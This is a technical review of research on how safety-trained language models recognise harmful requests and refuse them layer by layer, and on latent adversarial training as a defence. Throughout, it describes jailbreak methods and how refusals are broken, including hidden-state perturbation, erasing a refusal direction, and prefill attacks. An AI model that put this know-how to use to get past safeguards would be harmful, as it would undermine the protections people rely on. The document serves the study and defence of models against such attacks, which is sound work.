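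Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this point better in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, because they trained their probes without any jailbreaks. They trained a small network at each layer of seven open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and 1,000 descriptions of ordinary scenes at home. The best probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before generation began. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes flagged 91.1% of the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark as unsafe. When the researchers wrapped harmful requests in role-play and similar framing, the model's refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%.

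These results support the idea that harm is often still recognised when a jailbreak succeeds. However, the probes were trained on one kind of harmful content and transferred unevenly. Liu and colleagues combined several layers into one detector and tested it on a mix of tweets and harmful requests. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was between 0.60 and 0.78 for the six models they list. Guessing would give 0.5.

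Liu and colleagues report that the separation is strong at about 50–70% of depth, but recognition begins earlier. In Qwen3-4B, their example, the probes already worked well after the first layer and generally improved up to the last. One would expect this of a residual stream, where a signal persists unless a later layer cancels it.

Attempts to fool the probes also suggest that the signal is present at many depths. An optimiser that edited a suffix on the prompt fooled a one-layer detector every time, in 13.1 steps on average, but fooled the combined detector at most 58% of the time.

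Recognition does fail for some jailbreaks. In their 2026 survey of prompt-based attacks, Xu and colleagues tested Hidden State Guard, a defence derived from Zhou and colleagues' classifiers, on one Mistral model and one Llama model. It cut the success rate by at least 96% on both models for 11 of 13 attack methods. The exceptions were an attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation (cuts of 32% and 46%) and one that exploits models' uneven handling of different languages (20% and 49%). The classifier often couldn't detect the harm from the hidden states in those two attacks, and the models may not have represented it clearly either.

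Other teams' probes first became accurate at different depths, from the third layer for Winninger and colleagues to the tenth or eleventh for the 2024 concept-vector attack. This depth depends on the classifier and on how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

### From recognising harm to refusing

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which a model starts to treat harmful requests differently. They ran 100 ordinary and 100 malicious requests through four chat models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2B). At every layer they measured the average angle between the last-position hidden states of two requests, over 500 random draws, first for pairs of ordinary requests and then for pairs of one ordinary and one malicious request. The two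 averages were nearly equal in the first few layers. A gap opened in the middle layers, widened quickly and then levelled off. The base versions of three of these models showed no noticeable gap at any layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that base models can't tell malicious requests from ordinary ones.

Zhou and colleagues' probe results contradict that conclusion, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. Suppose every state has length 100, and harmful and harmless states differ by 5 along one direction, in which each group has a standard deviation of 1. A probe using that direction would classify more than 99% of states correctly. But that difference turns a state by only about 3 degrees, which differences between topics could easily hide. On this account, only a small part of a base model's hidden state depends on whether the input is harmful, and safety training makes that part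 much larger.

To test whether these middle layers matter for refusal, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 7–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2. The number of malicious requests that the model was inclined to answer fell from 29 to 9.

The researchers describe these "safety layers" as recognising malicious questions, but their experiment better fits the idea that the layers produce refusal. To locate the layers precisely, they tracked how often the model wrongly refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. This measure responds more clearly to small changes in the range of layers than the number of malicious requests answered does. If strengthening a layer changes refusals of harmless questions so readily, the layer is probably pushing the model towards refusal in general, not improving its judgement of what is harmful.

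Li and colleagues also found that freezing the safety layers while fine-tuning the rest of the model largely preserved its refusals, whereas freezing other layers did not. This is further evidence that the model uses the safety layers when it refuses. The exact range of these layers is less certain because the researchers gave all four models the same generic instruction format instead of each model's own chat template.

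The template itself contributes to refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports what happens when researchers remove the template's closing markers from harmful requests:

| Model | Refusal rate with closing markers (%) | Refusal rate without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 98.0 | 81.3 |

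Hidden states at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the closing markers cluster by whether the model will refuse it. The two groupings don't always match. Steering along the harmfulness direction can also cause refusal, so refusal alone can't show that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separate. The paper therefore uses a further task in which steering along the two directions has opposite effects on the reply.

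This evidence places harm recognition and refusal at different token positions. An early layer may do different jobs at different positions, and a layer sweep that perturbs only the last position would miss what the layer does at earlier ones. The separation also means that attention must carry the information about harm from the request to the markers.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of the second step in the middle layers by applying the unembedding matrix to the hidden states there. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, words with a positive tone appeared for ordinary requests and words with a negative tone for malicious ones, at about layers 16 to 24 of 32. Later layers turned them into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. The base model's middle layers produced neutral formatting words such as "answer" for both kinds of request.

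The researchers also measured how consistently the same words appeared across malicious requests. Consistency averaged 0.81 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 0.25 for Vicuna-7B, which was much easier to jailbreak. Across seven models, consistency correlated with attack success at −0.81 for jailbreak prompts and −0.52 for plain malicious ones. Seven models is a small sample, and the published table seems to list one Mistral model's figures in the wrong columns, because the model's stated average doesn't match its eight layer values.

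Zhou and colleagues then replaced the last position's state at the 23rd layer with the state from a harmless question about photo editing, and the words decoded from later layers became consistently affirmative. The state at that depth therefore strongly affects how the reply begins. But they replaced the entire state, including any information about the topic, so the result doesn't isolate a signal of approval or disapproval. Decoding with the unembedding matrix may also miss information in the middle layers, so refusal may be settled before layers 16–24.

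### Deleting and editing layers

Deleting layers is another way to test whether they are used. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers, up to half the network, and gave the shortened models 100 harmful requests from AdvBench without any jailbreak. When a reply became harmful, they recorded the deleted layers. In all four models, the layers recorded most often were early ones. The researchers selected layers 2–6 for Mistral-7B and 4–6 for Llama-2-7B, and found that almost none of the later layers took part in refusing.

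Deletion experiments are strong evidence that refusal depends on these layers, but not that the layers compute it. Early layers assemble words from fragments, as the work on detokenization showed, and later layers depend on that result for every task. A model that can't assemble the word for a weapon may fail to refuse a request about it.

The search procedure may also favour early layers. It starts at layer 1 and stops once a deletion produces a harmful reply. If it moves upwards through the network, as the description suggests, it will find an early run of layers before reaching a later one that might have worked as well.

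Zhao and colleagues then used their result to build a defence. They retrained the early safety layers together with layers 13–15 so that the last layers, 29–31, decoded to a refusal. Attack success on Mistral-7B, averaged over several jailbreak methods, fell to 11.3%, and on Llama-2-7B it fell almost to zero. The researchers deliberately included layers 13–15, which contributed little to refusal before the edit, so the defence's success shows that training can make those layers contribute but doesn't confirm that refusal normally takes shape in the early layers.

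In their experiments, some layers still gave refusal words a relatively high probability when a jailbreak succeeded, while several of the last layers favoured the words of the harmful reply. A jailbreak may therefore change the final output without changing which words are favoured at every layer.

### Why the studies disagree about depth

The table orders these findings by relative depth. It also includes three comparisons between kinds of prompts, from Liu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues' survey, and Gao, Geng and colleagues' *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2025).

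| Study | What the researchers compared or changed | Where the effect appears | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Probes for harmful and ordinary requests | First few of 32 layers | Below 0.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Deletion of layers | Layers 2–6 of 32 | 0.06–0.19 |
| Li and colleagues | Rescaling of layers | Layers 7–12 of 32 | 0.22–0.38 |
| Gao and colleagues | Jailbreak and plain harmful prompts | Low and middle layers | No exact range |
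| Zhou and colleagues | Words decoded from hidden states | Layers 16–24 of 32 | 0.50–0.75 |
| Liu and colleagues | Wrapped and original harmful prompts | After layer 25 of 28 | Above 0.89 |
| Xu and colleagues | Successful and failed jailbreak prompts | Final layers | Near 1 |

The upper and middle rows show a fairly consistent order. Harm becomes readable in the early layers, safety training has its largest effect from the first third of the network onward, and refusal words appear after the midpoint. The studies that compare kinds of prompts disagree most sharply with one another.

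Gao and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements to small samples. They ran 32,507 ordinary, harmful and jailbreak prompts through Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers, and mapped the hidden states at the last token position in two dimensions. The states for jailbreak prompts moved out of the region that plain harmful prompts occupied. This shift began in the low layers and was largest in the low and middle layers.

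Their warning about sample size is well founded. When they repeated an earlier analysis with 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated harmful from ordinary prompts, but no line did with 5,000 of each. They conclude that the two kinds of prompt overlap in most layers, which seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' accurate linear probes. But two groups can overlap in a two-dimensional plot and still be easy to separate in the original 4,096 dimensions.

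Gao and colleagues also shifted the states of harmful prompts in random directions, and found that the model abruptly stopped refusing within a certain range of distances, roughly 10 to 20 units at layer 0. Deeper layers needed larger shifts. They infer that the region of safe states expands with depth. Because they used absolute distances, the same result would appear if the hidden-state vectors simply grew longer from layer to layer.

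They then built a defence that pulls extreme values in the hidden states back towards the normal range, and found that it worked best in the low and middle layers. It blocked more than 98% of jailbreak attempts on average. This is better evidence than the maps are that these layers matter to jailbreaks, because it comes from changing the hidden states and observing the replies.

Xu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their survey. For each attack method, they averaged the hidden states of successful and failed prompts separately, then measured the distance between the two averages at each layer. For most methods the distance was greatest in the final layers, where they locate the model's decision-making. The averages tended to diverge sharply near the output for attacks that rewrite or encode the request, and gradually from the middle layers for two other attacks.

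One study compares jailbreak prompts with plain harmful requests, and the other compares successful jailbreak prompts with failed ones. A jailbreak prompt contains different words from a plain harmful request, so their states can differ from the first layers onward whether or not the jailbreak works. Successful and failed prompts from the same attack are much more alike, but they reliably lead to different replies, and the last layer's state determines the first word of the reply. If one group leads to "Sure" and the other to "Sorry", their final states must differ, even if the outcome was determined ten layers earlier.

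Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between harmful prompts and reworded versions of them in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The similarity was about 0.7 to 0.8 from the earliest layers through the middle ones, then fell below 0.6 after layer 25 for role-play and similar framing. They interpret this drop as the point where the model overrides its refusal, but it could equally be where an earlier, smaller difference becomes large enough to make the model select different words.

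Some widely used software returns the last layer's state after the final normalisation but the other layers' states before it. This may exaggerate the survey's result, since a sudden change at exactly the last layer could come partly from the normalisation.

The deletion experiments are also evidence against the decision to refuse being made in the final layers. Zhao and colleagues removed long runs of layers, and hardly any of the runs whose removal turned refusals into harmful replies were late in the network.

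## What middle-layer sensitivity does and does not show about refusal

When researchers delete or strengthen layers, refusal changes most in the first two fifths of the network, while refusal words become readable only after the midpoint. Layer sweeps seem to give a simpler answer. In safety-trained models, attacks succeed most often somewhere around the middle, so perhaps the middle layers compute refusal. The inference has four premises:

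1. Attacks on safety-trained models succeed most often at the middle layers.
2. The models cause this pattern, not the perturbation budget or the scoring.
3. The pattern is specific to refusal, so the same perturbations don't disturb other behaviours in the same way.
4. The layer where a small change most easily reverses a behaviour is the layer that computes it.

Gu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They hypothesize that safety training mainly changes a model's output probabilities and does little to restructure its internal representations. That doesn't fit easily with a refusal mechanism in the middle layers, because building one would restructure those representations.

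### The case for the inference

Gu and colleagues measure how a perturbation changes the probability of a model's original reply. They treat that reply like a label in a two-way classification, because responding to a harmful request is close to a choice between refusing and complying.

Many features of the request affect whether the model refuses, and that choice then shapes every word of the reply. If the model passes the choice through a narrow stage, such as a single direction in the hidden state, an attacker needs to make only a small change there, because later layers will turn it into a whole answer. An earlier intervention would have to alter the many features that mark the request as harmful, and a later one would have to force the words of the reply one at a time. Attacks should therefore succeed most often at the narrow stage.

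Some other evidence fits this picture. Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals by erasing one direction, and Li and colleagues strengthened refusal by scaling up layers 7–12 of a 32-layer model. In the sweep by Gu and colleagues, all three tuned models with published peak positions peaked earlier than their base versions, which may mean that safety training created a new sensitive region or moved an old one.

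### Whether the models cause the peak

The sweeps only loosely support a peak in the middle layers. Most of the peaks are plateaus, their height varies with the random seed, and only three of the five models in Kirch and colleagues' steering experiments had a clear peak in the middle.

The budget is less of a concern for Gu and colleagues' sweep than for others, because their noise was as long as the hidden state at every layer. If anything, a relative budget may favour late layers. Suppose that hidden states in a 4,096-dimensional model have length 50 in the middle of the network and 150 near the end, and that refusal depends on a signal of the same absolute size at both depths. Noise as long as the state would have a standard deviation of 0.8 along any given direction in the middle and 2.3 near the end, so the late noise would disturb the signal three times as much. The tuned models still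 peak around the middle, which mildly supports the inference.

Casper and colleagues compared two ways of measuring perturbation size, one of which accounts for how much each entry in the hidden state varies, and found no clear difference in their results. But they were studying how well a model trains against perturbations at one chosen layer, so the choice of measure could still matter when comparing different layers.

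Scoring is a larger worry. Gu and colleagues' judge counted nonsensical replies as safe, so attack success could peak in the middle layers because noise garbles replies less there. The researchers measured how garbled the attacked replies were, but they reported an average for each model, not for each layer.

### Whether the peak is specific to refusal

Applying the same noise to harmless requests would show whether the middle layers' sensitivity is specific to refusal. If noise at layer 14 also makes a model get arithmetic wrong or answer in the wrong language, the layer is generally fragile. Gu and colleagues report no such comparison. They do test mathematics and common-sense reasoning, but only to check that their defence leaves ordinary performance intact. Their probe of the original reply's probability can't show this either, since that probability would also fall if noise pushed a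 model away from a correct arithmetic answer.

Base models are the closest thing to a comparison. In the main sweep, random noise at the peak layer produced harmful replies more often in the base versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B than in the tuned ones. A high attack success rate at a peak layer evidently doesn't require a trained refusal mechanism.

Base models are an imperfect control, though, because the attack may affect them differently. Suppose a base model would answer 70% of harmful requests, and an experimenter tests only the ones it happened not to answer. Any disturbance that produces a fresh reply could then yield a harmful one up to 70% of the time, without breaking anything in the model. The benchmark used to locate the peaks selects its cases this way. A tuned model refuses nearly every harmful request, so a fresh reply would usually be another refusal.

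The difference in peak position between base and tuned models is more suggestive, but it comes from three pairs. If safety training had no effect on peak position, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the tuned model peaked earlier in all three.

The success of random directions also counts against the idea that this sensitivity is specific to refusal, because random noise barely changes the state along any one refusal direction while disturbing everything else. The attacked model often still writes a relevant answer, which is evidence that refusal is more fragile than fluency. Showing that this gap is widest in the middle layers would require measuring each behaviour across layers.

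The best evidence on the other side comes from gradient attacks, which helped much more against the tuned models than against the base models. Directions chosen to affect compliance therefore seem to matter more after safety training. This suggests that refusal has its own sensitive directions, but it doesn't show which layers contain them, because a gradient is available at every layer.

Sensitivity can also vary while refusal behavior stays the same. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* describes models built to behave safely in ordinary tests while remaining vulnerable to changes in their hidden states. It calls the difference between safety in ordinary tests and safety under such changes the audit gap, and measures it by fine-tuning the models on harmful data and by perturbing one layer at a time. If such models can exist, a layer-by-layer vulnerability curve depends on more than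 whether the model refuses, so its shape need not show how the model produces a refusal.

### Whether sensitivity marks the place of computation

Even a real, refusal-specific peak in sensitivity would show where the model computes refusal only if behaviours are easiest to reverse in the layers that compute them, and that isn't always true. An attacker at the last layer can use a modest vector read off the unembedding matrix to replace the first word of a refusal, but that doesn't mean the last layer identified the request as harmful. Random noise in the embeddings also broke refusals in Dubey and colleagues' experiments, though the embedding matrix is only a lookup table.

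#### The middle as a compromise

Attack success can peak in the middle layers even if no layer has a special role in refusal. An effective perturbation needs something meaningful to act on and enough remaining layers to turn the change into a reply. Suppose the share of the request's meaning that the model has extracted grows in proportion to relative depth x, and the share of the network that can still respond to a change is 1 − x. If success is proportional to x(1 − x), it peaks halfway through the network, where the product is 0.25, compared with 0.09 at relative depths of 0.1 and 0.9.

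The curve would look the same for any behaviour that depends on the meaning of a request, such as whether the model replies in French or answers yes to a question, so the missing comparison with harmless behaviours matters a lot.

#### Writing in one place and reading in another

The residual stream carries information forward, so a layer can write a signal that a much later layer reads. Suppose layer 10 adds 6 units along a refusal direction, layer 20 triggers refusal if the total exceeds 3, and no other layer uses the direction. If an attacker subtracts 6 units at the output of layer 12, the total at layer 20 is zero and the model complies. Subtracting them at layer 19 has the same effect. So does subtracting them at layer 3, because layer 10 then brings the total from −6 back to zero. Subtracting them after layer 20 has no effect.

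In this model, the success curve is flat up to layer 19 and then drops. The drop marks the layer that reads the signal, but the curve does not show which layer wrote it. In a real network, other layers would respond to the attacker's vector and might correct it, as Winninger and colleagues saw after early perturbations. Attacks at early layers would then succeed less often, leaving a plateau in the middle layers. The centre of that plateau need not be the layer that writes the signal or the one that reads it.

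#### Refusal spread over many layers

Suppose instead that each of the ten layers from 5 to 14 adds one unit along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if the total at layer 25 is more than five. Removing five units anywhere before layer 25 makes the model comply, so all those depths look equally fragile. If one of the ten layers is deleted, nine units remain and the model still refuses, but it complies if five are deleted. No single layer computes refusal in this example, so a search for the most important layer would return whichever one happened to score highest in that experiment.

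#### Locating and changing facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reported a similar problem in research on factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they examined causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input, restores the original hidden state at one point, and records whether the model recovers the right fact. Other researchers had used this method to decide which layers to edit when replacing a fact. Hase and colleagues found that its results gave no insight into which layers were best to edit. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

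That study tested the opposite inference, from where information seemed to be to where a change would work, and it concerned weights rather than temporary changes to hidden states. Still, if the location of information does not reveal where an intervention works best, then an intervention's success at a particular layer is a poor guide to where the model holds the information.

A middle peak slightly favours a middle-layer refusal mechanism, because every version of that hypothesis predicts one and the rival hypotheses sometimes predict something else. The less often the rivals do so, the weaker the evidence. If the mechanism would produce a middle peak 90% of the time and the rivals 70% of the time, someone who began with even odds should end up only 56% confident in the mechanism.

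### Training against perturbed layers

Developers can also perturb chosen layers during training and see which choice protects the model best. In latent adversarial training, an adversary looks for a harmful perturbation δ of limited size ε, and the developer then updates the model's weights θ to behave well despite it:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( g(f(x) + δ), y )

Here f stands for the layers up to the injection layer, g for the layers after it, x for the request and y for the desired reply. The adversary in this version is untargeted.

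#### How earlier work chose its layers

The two 2024 papers that the later work builds on chose layers by how well they worked and made no claim about where refusal happens. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and kept those that gave good performance on both ordinary and adversarial inputs. They chose relatively early layers in transformers, such as layer 3 of 24 in a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, but a layer near the end of the network in an image classifier.

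They also trained models with random perturbations of the same length as the adversarial ones. For the text classifier, the adversarial perturbations didn't always beat the random ones, and the adversarial ones improved on embedding perturbations by only about 1% in the area under the curve of ordinary accuracy against robustness. The best layer to train on evidently depends on the task and the type of network.

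Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to resist jailbreaks while applying targeted perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attacks that prefill the reply succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% when the researchers added embedding and hidden-state adversaries. Because they added these adversaries together, the results don't show how much each adversary or layer contributed.

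The same approach helped with behaviours unrelated to refusing plainly worded requests. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to remove backdoors, in which a secret trigger phrase makes a model behave harmfully. Preference training alone was mostly ineffective, but adding the perturbations greatly weakened the backdoors in all five models, even without knowledge of the trigger.

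For unlearning hazardous knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by perturbing the hidden state just before the layer on which the unlearning method operated, so in this case the best layer depended on where the defence acted. They say their results support, but don't yet confirm, the idea that this kind of training removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour.

#### Training on the fragile layers

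Gu and colleagues used the results of their sweep to choose which layers to add noise to during training. Their method, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, uses the cases in which noise had turned a safe reply into a harmful one. For each case, they add new noise at the layer where the attack succeeded and train the model to give its original, safe reply. They train for only 20 steps on 60% of the cases and keep the rest for testing.

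The training can damage general ability, so they then average the trained weights with the original ones. They keep as much of the training as they can while holding accuracy on a common-sense test within 5 points of its original value. The share they keep ranges from 10% to 50%.

| Model | Share of trained change kept | Peak layer before and after | Peak rate before | Peak rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
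| Llama-3.2-3B base | 0.2 | 17, then 16 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 9, then 7 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 0.3 | 27, then 14 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 14, then 19 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.2 | 23, then 15 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 17, then 14 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The peak attack success rate fell in every model, as did the rates on either side of the peak. Models that kept more of the change from training generally had larger drops. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept only a tenth of the change and improved least, while the model with the largest drop kept half. The differences between models may therefore depend more on how much training each could tolerate than on how well its fragile layers were identified.

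The training does not clearly show whether those layers were special. If the fragile layer contained the refusal mechanism, strengthening it should remove the weakness, and any remaining peak should be at another layer. The peaks did move, five of them earlier and one later, but they could easily have moved by chance. The published rates after training all fit a test set of 40 requests, which would be 40% of the original 100. If so, the attack succeeded on five requests at the new peak layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with three and two at the neighbouring layers.

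The experiment also doesn't test whether the choice of layers mattered, because the researchers did not train another copy of each model with noise at layers where attacks rarely succeeded. The training noise covers many layers, not just the peak, since every successful attack contributes its own layer. The researchers also do not report restricting weight changes to the perturbed layer, so the changes that help the model withstand the noise could be anywhere in the network.

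Results on other requests were uneven. On the 420 AdvBench requests that the researchers hadn't used to build their benchmark, the success rate for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 7.4% to 1.9%. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful instructions, it fell from 62.8% to 15.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AdvBench rate barely changed, from 45.5% to 44.5%. The paper doesn't state whether these tests included noise. Llama's starting rate suggests that they did, because Gu and colleagues report extremely low compliance from that model without an attack.

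They also didn't test whether the trained models refuse more harmless requests. A model trained to repeat its refusals under noise might simply become more likely to refuse, and tests of arithmetic and common sense wouldn't detect this.

#### Training without harmful requests

A later study, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), compared single layers under one training method, Latent Personality Alignment. The method trains a model to reply that it does not agree with 66 negative statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while an adversary perturbs its hidden states to make it agree. The statements contain no harmful requests, but in Qwen3-8B the training cut the success of direct harmful requests and five jailbreak methods to nearly zero.

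Merzouk and colleagues restricted the adversary to one layer at a time and found that training on layers 8 to 16 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, a relative depth of about 0.2 to 0.45, reduced attack success most. Adversaries at the embeddings or the final layers helped much less. A combined adversary at the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 reached any given level of protection in fewer steps than a single-layer adversary, so they adopted it.

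This result measures the benefit of training at those layers, not the success of attacks there. The last layer is probably the easiest to attack, since an attacker there can force the model to output almost any word, but it is also probably among the least useful to train on. Training against such an attacker mostly teaches the model to outweigh a vector added just before its output, which is unlikely to help against a jailbreak written in ordinary text.

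Merzouk and colleagues suggest that their result arises because hidden states at intermediate depth have moved beyond surface wording but aren't yet tied to particular output words. This is the compromise explanation applied to personality traits instead of refusal. If middle layers are a good place to train a model to disagree with "I insult people", their usefulness is probably not unique to refusal.

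The training might still have acted through refusal, because its system prompt told the model that it could decline to answer and gave it a sentence for doing so. When the researchers removed that sentence and retrained the model, direct requests still succeeded as attacks only 4% of the time. But personality training did raise the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 53% to 66%. A version of Sheshadri and colleagues' method, which trains on explicit refusals, raised it to 99%.

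The researchers report one absolute limit on the perturbation's length, which complicates the comparison between layers. An adversary at a layer with longer hidden states would have had a smaller relative effect. This is less worrying because raising the limit beyond a sixth of the value they used brought little further benefit. However, they don't report whether that held at each layer separately, and they don't give a rate for each layer in their comparison.

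### Experiments that could separate the explanations

#### Matched budgets

Measuring the smallest effective perturbation at each layer, and counting garbled replies, would show whether attack success still peaks in the middle layers when the perturbation budget and scoring change. Comparing each adversarial perturbation with a random one of the same size, as Casper and colleagues do, would separate the effect of its direction from the effect of its size.

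#### Harmless behaviours

The harmless behaviours should also involve a choice between two kinds of opening, such as agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, or replying in English or French. The model should make these choices about as firmly as it chooses to refuse. If it starts a refusal with 99% probability, the log-odds of refusing are about 4.6. A behaviour with 90% probability has log-odds of only 2.2 and would be easier to reverse at any layer. Experimenters could match requests on log-odds before comparing the curves.

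#### Restoring states

An experimenter runs a request that the model refuses and saves its hidden states. They run it again with an attack that makes the model comply, restore one saved state at one layer and position, and see whether the refusal returns. Restoring the last position's state after the last layer will always bring back the first word of the original response, because that state alone determines it. The earliest layer at which restoration works is the informative result, because it shows that the information needed for refusal has reached that position by that layer.

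Restoring a whole state can't single out a layer, because the state contains everything that earlier layers added to it. Restoring only one layer's update comes closer. The explanations make different predictions for these tests:

| Explanation | Curves for refusal and matched harmless behaviours | Effect of restoring one layer's update |
|---|---|---|
| A middle layer computes refusal | Only refusal peaks at that layer | That layer's update brings refusal back |
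| The middle is a compromise | All the behaviours peak in the middle | No layer stands out |
| The middle is generally fragile | Noise there also damages fluency and arithmetic | No layer stands out |
| One layer writes refusal and another reads it | Success falls after the reading layer | The reader's update helps after any earlier attack, the writer's only if the attack came before it |
| Refusal is spread over many layers | Refusal has a broad plateau | No single update is enough, but several together are |

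Real results would be less clear-cut than these predictions, because restored and damaged layers still interact. Two explanations could also be true at once. For example, refusal could be spread over a dozen layers in a region where every behaviour is fragile.

#### Training on other layers

Experimenters could repeat Gu and colleagues' training with the same noise and number of steps, but at the layers where attacks succeeded least. They would need to keep the same share of the trained change in both versions and test on far more than 40 requests. If training at those layers lowered the peak just as much, the fragile layers would have no special role in the defence.
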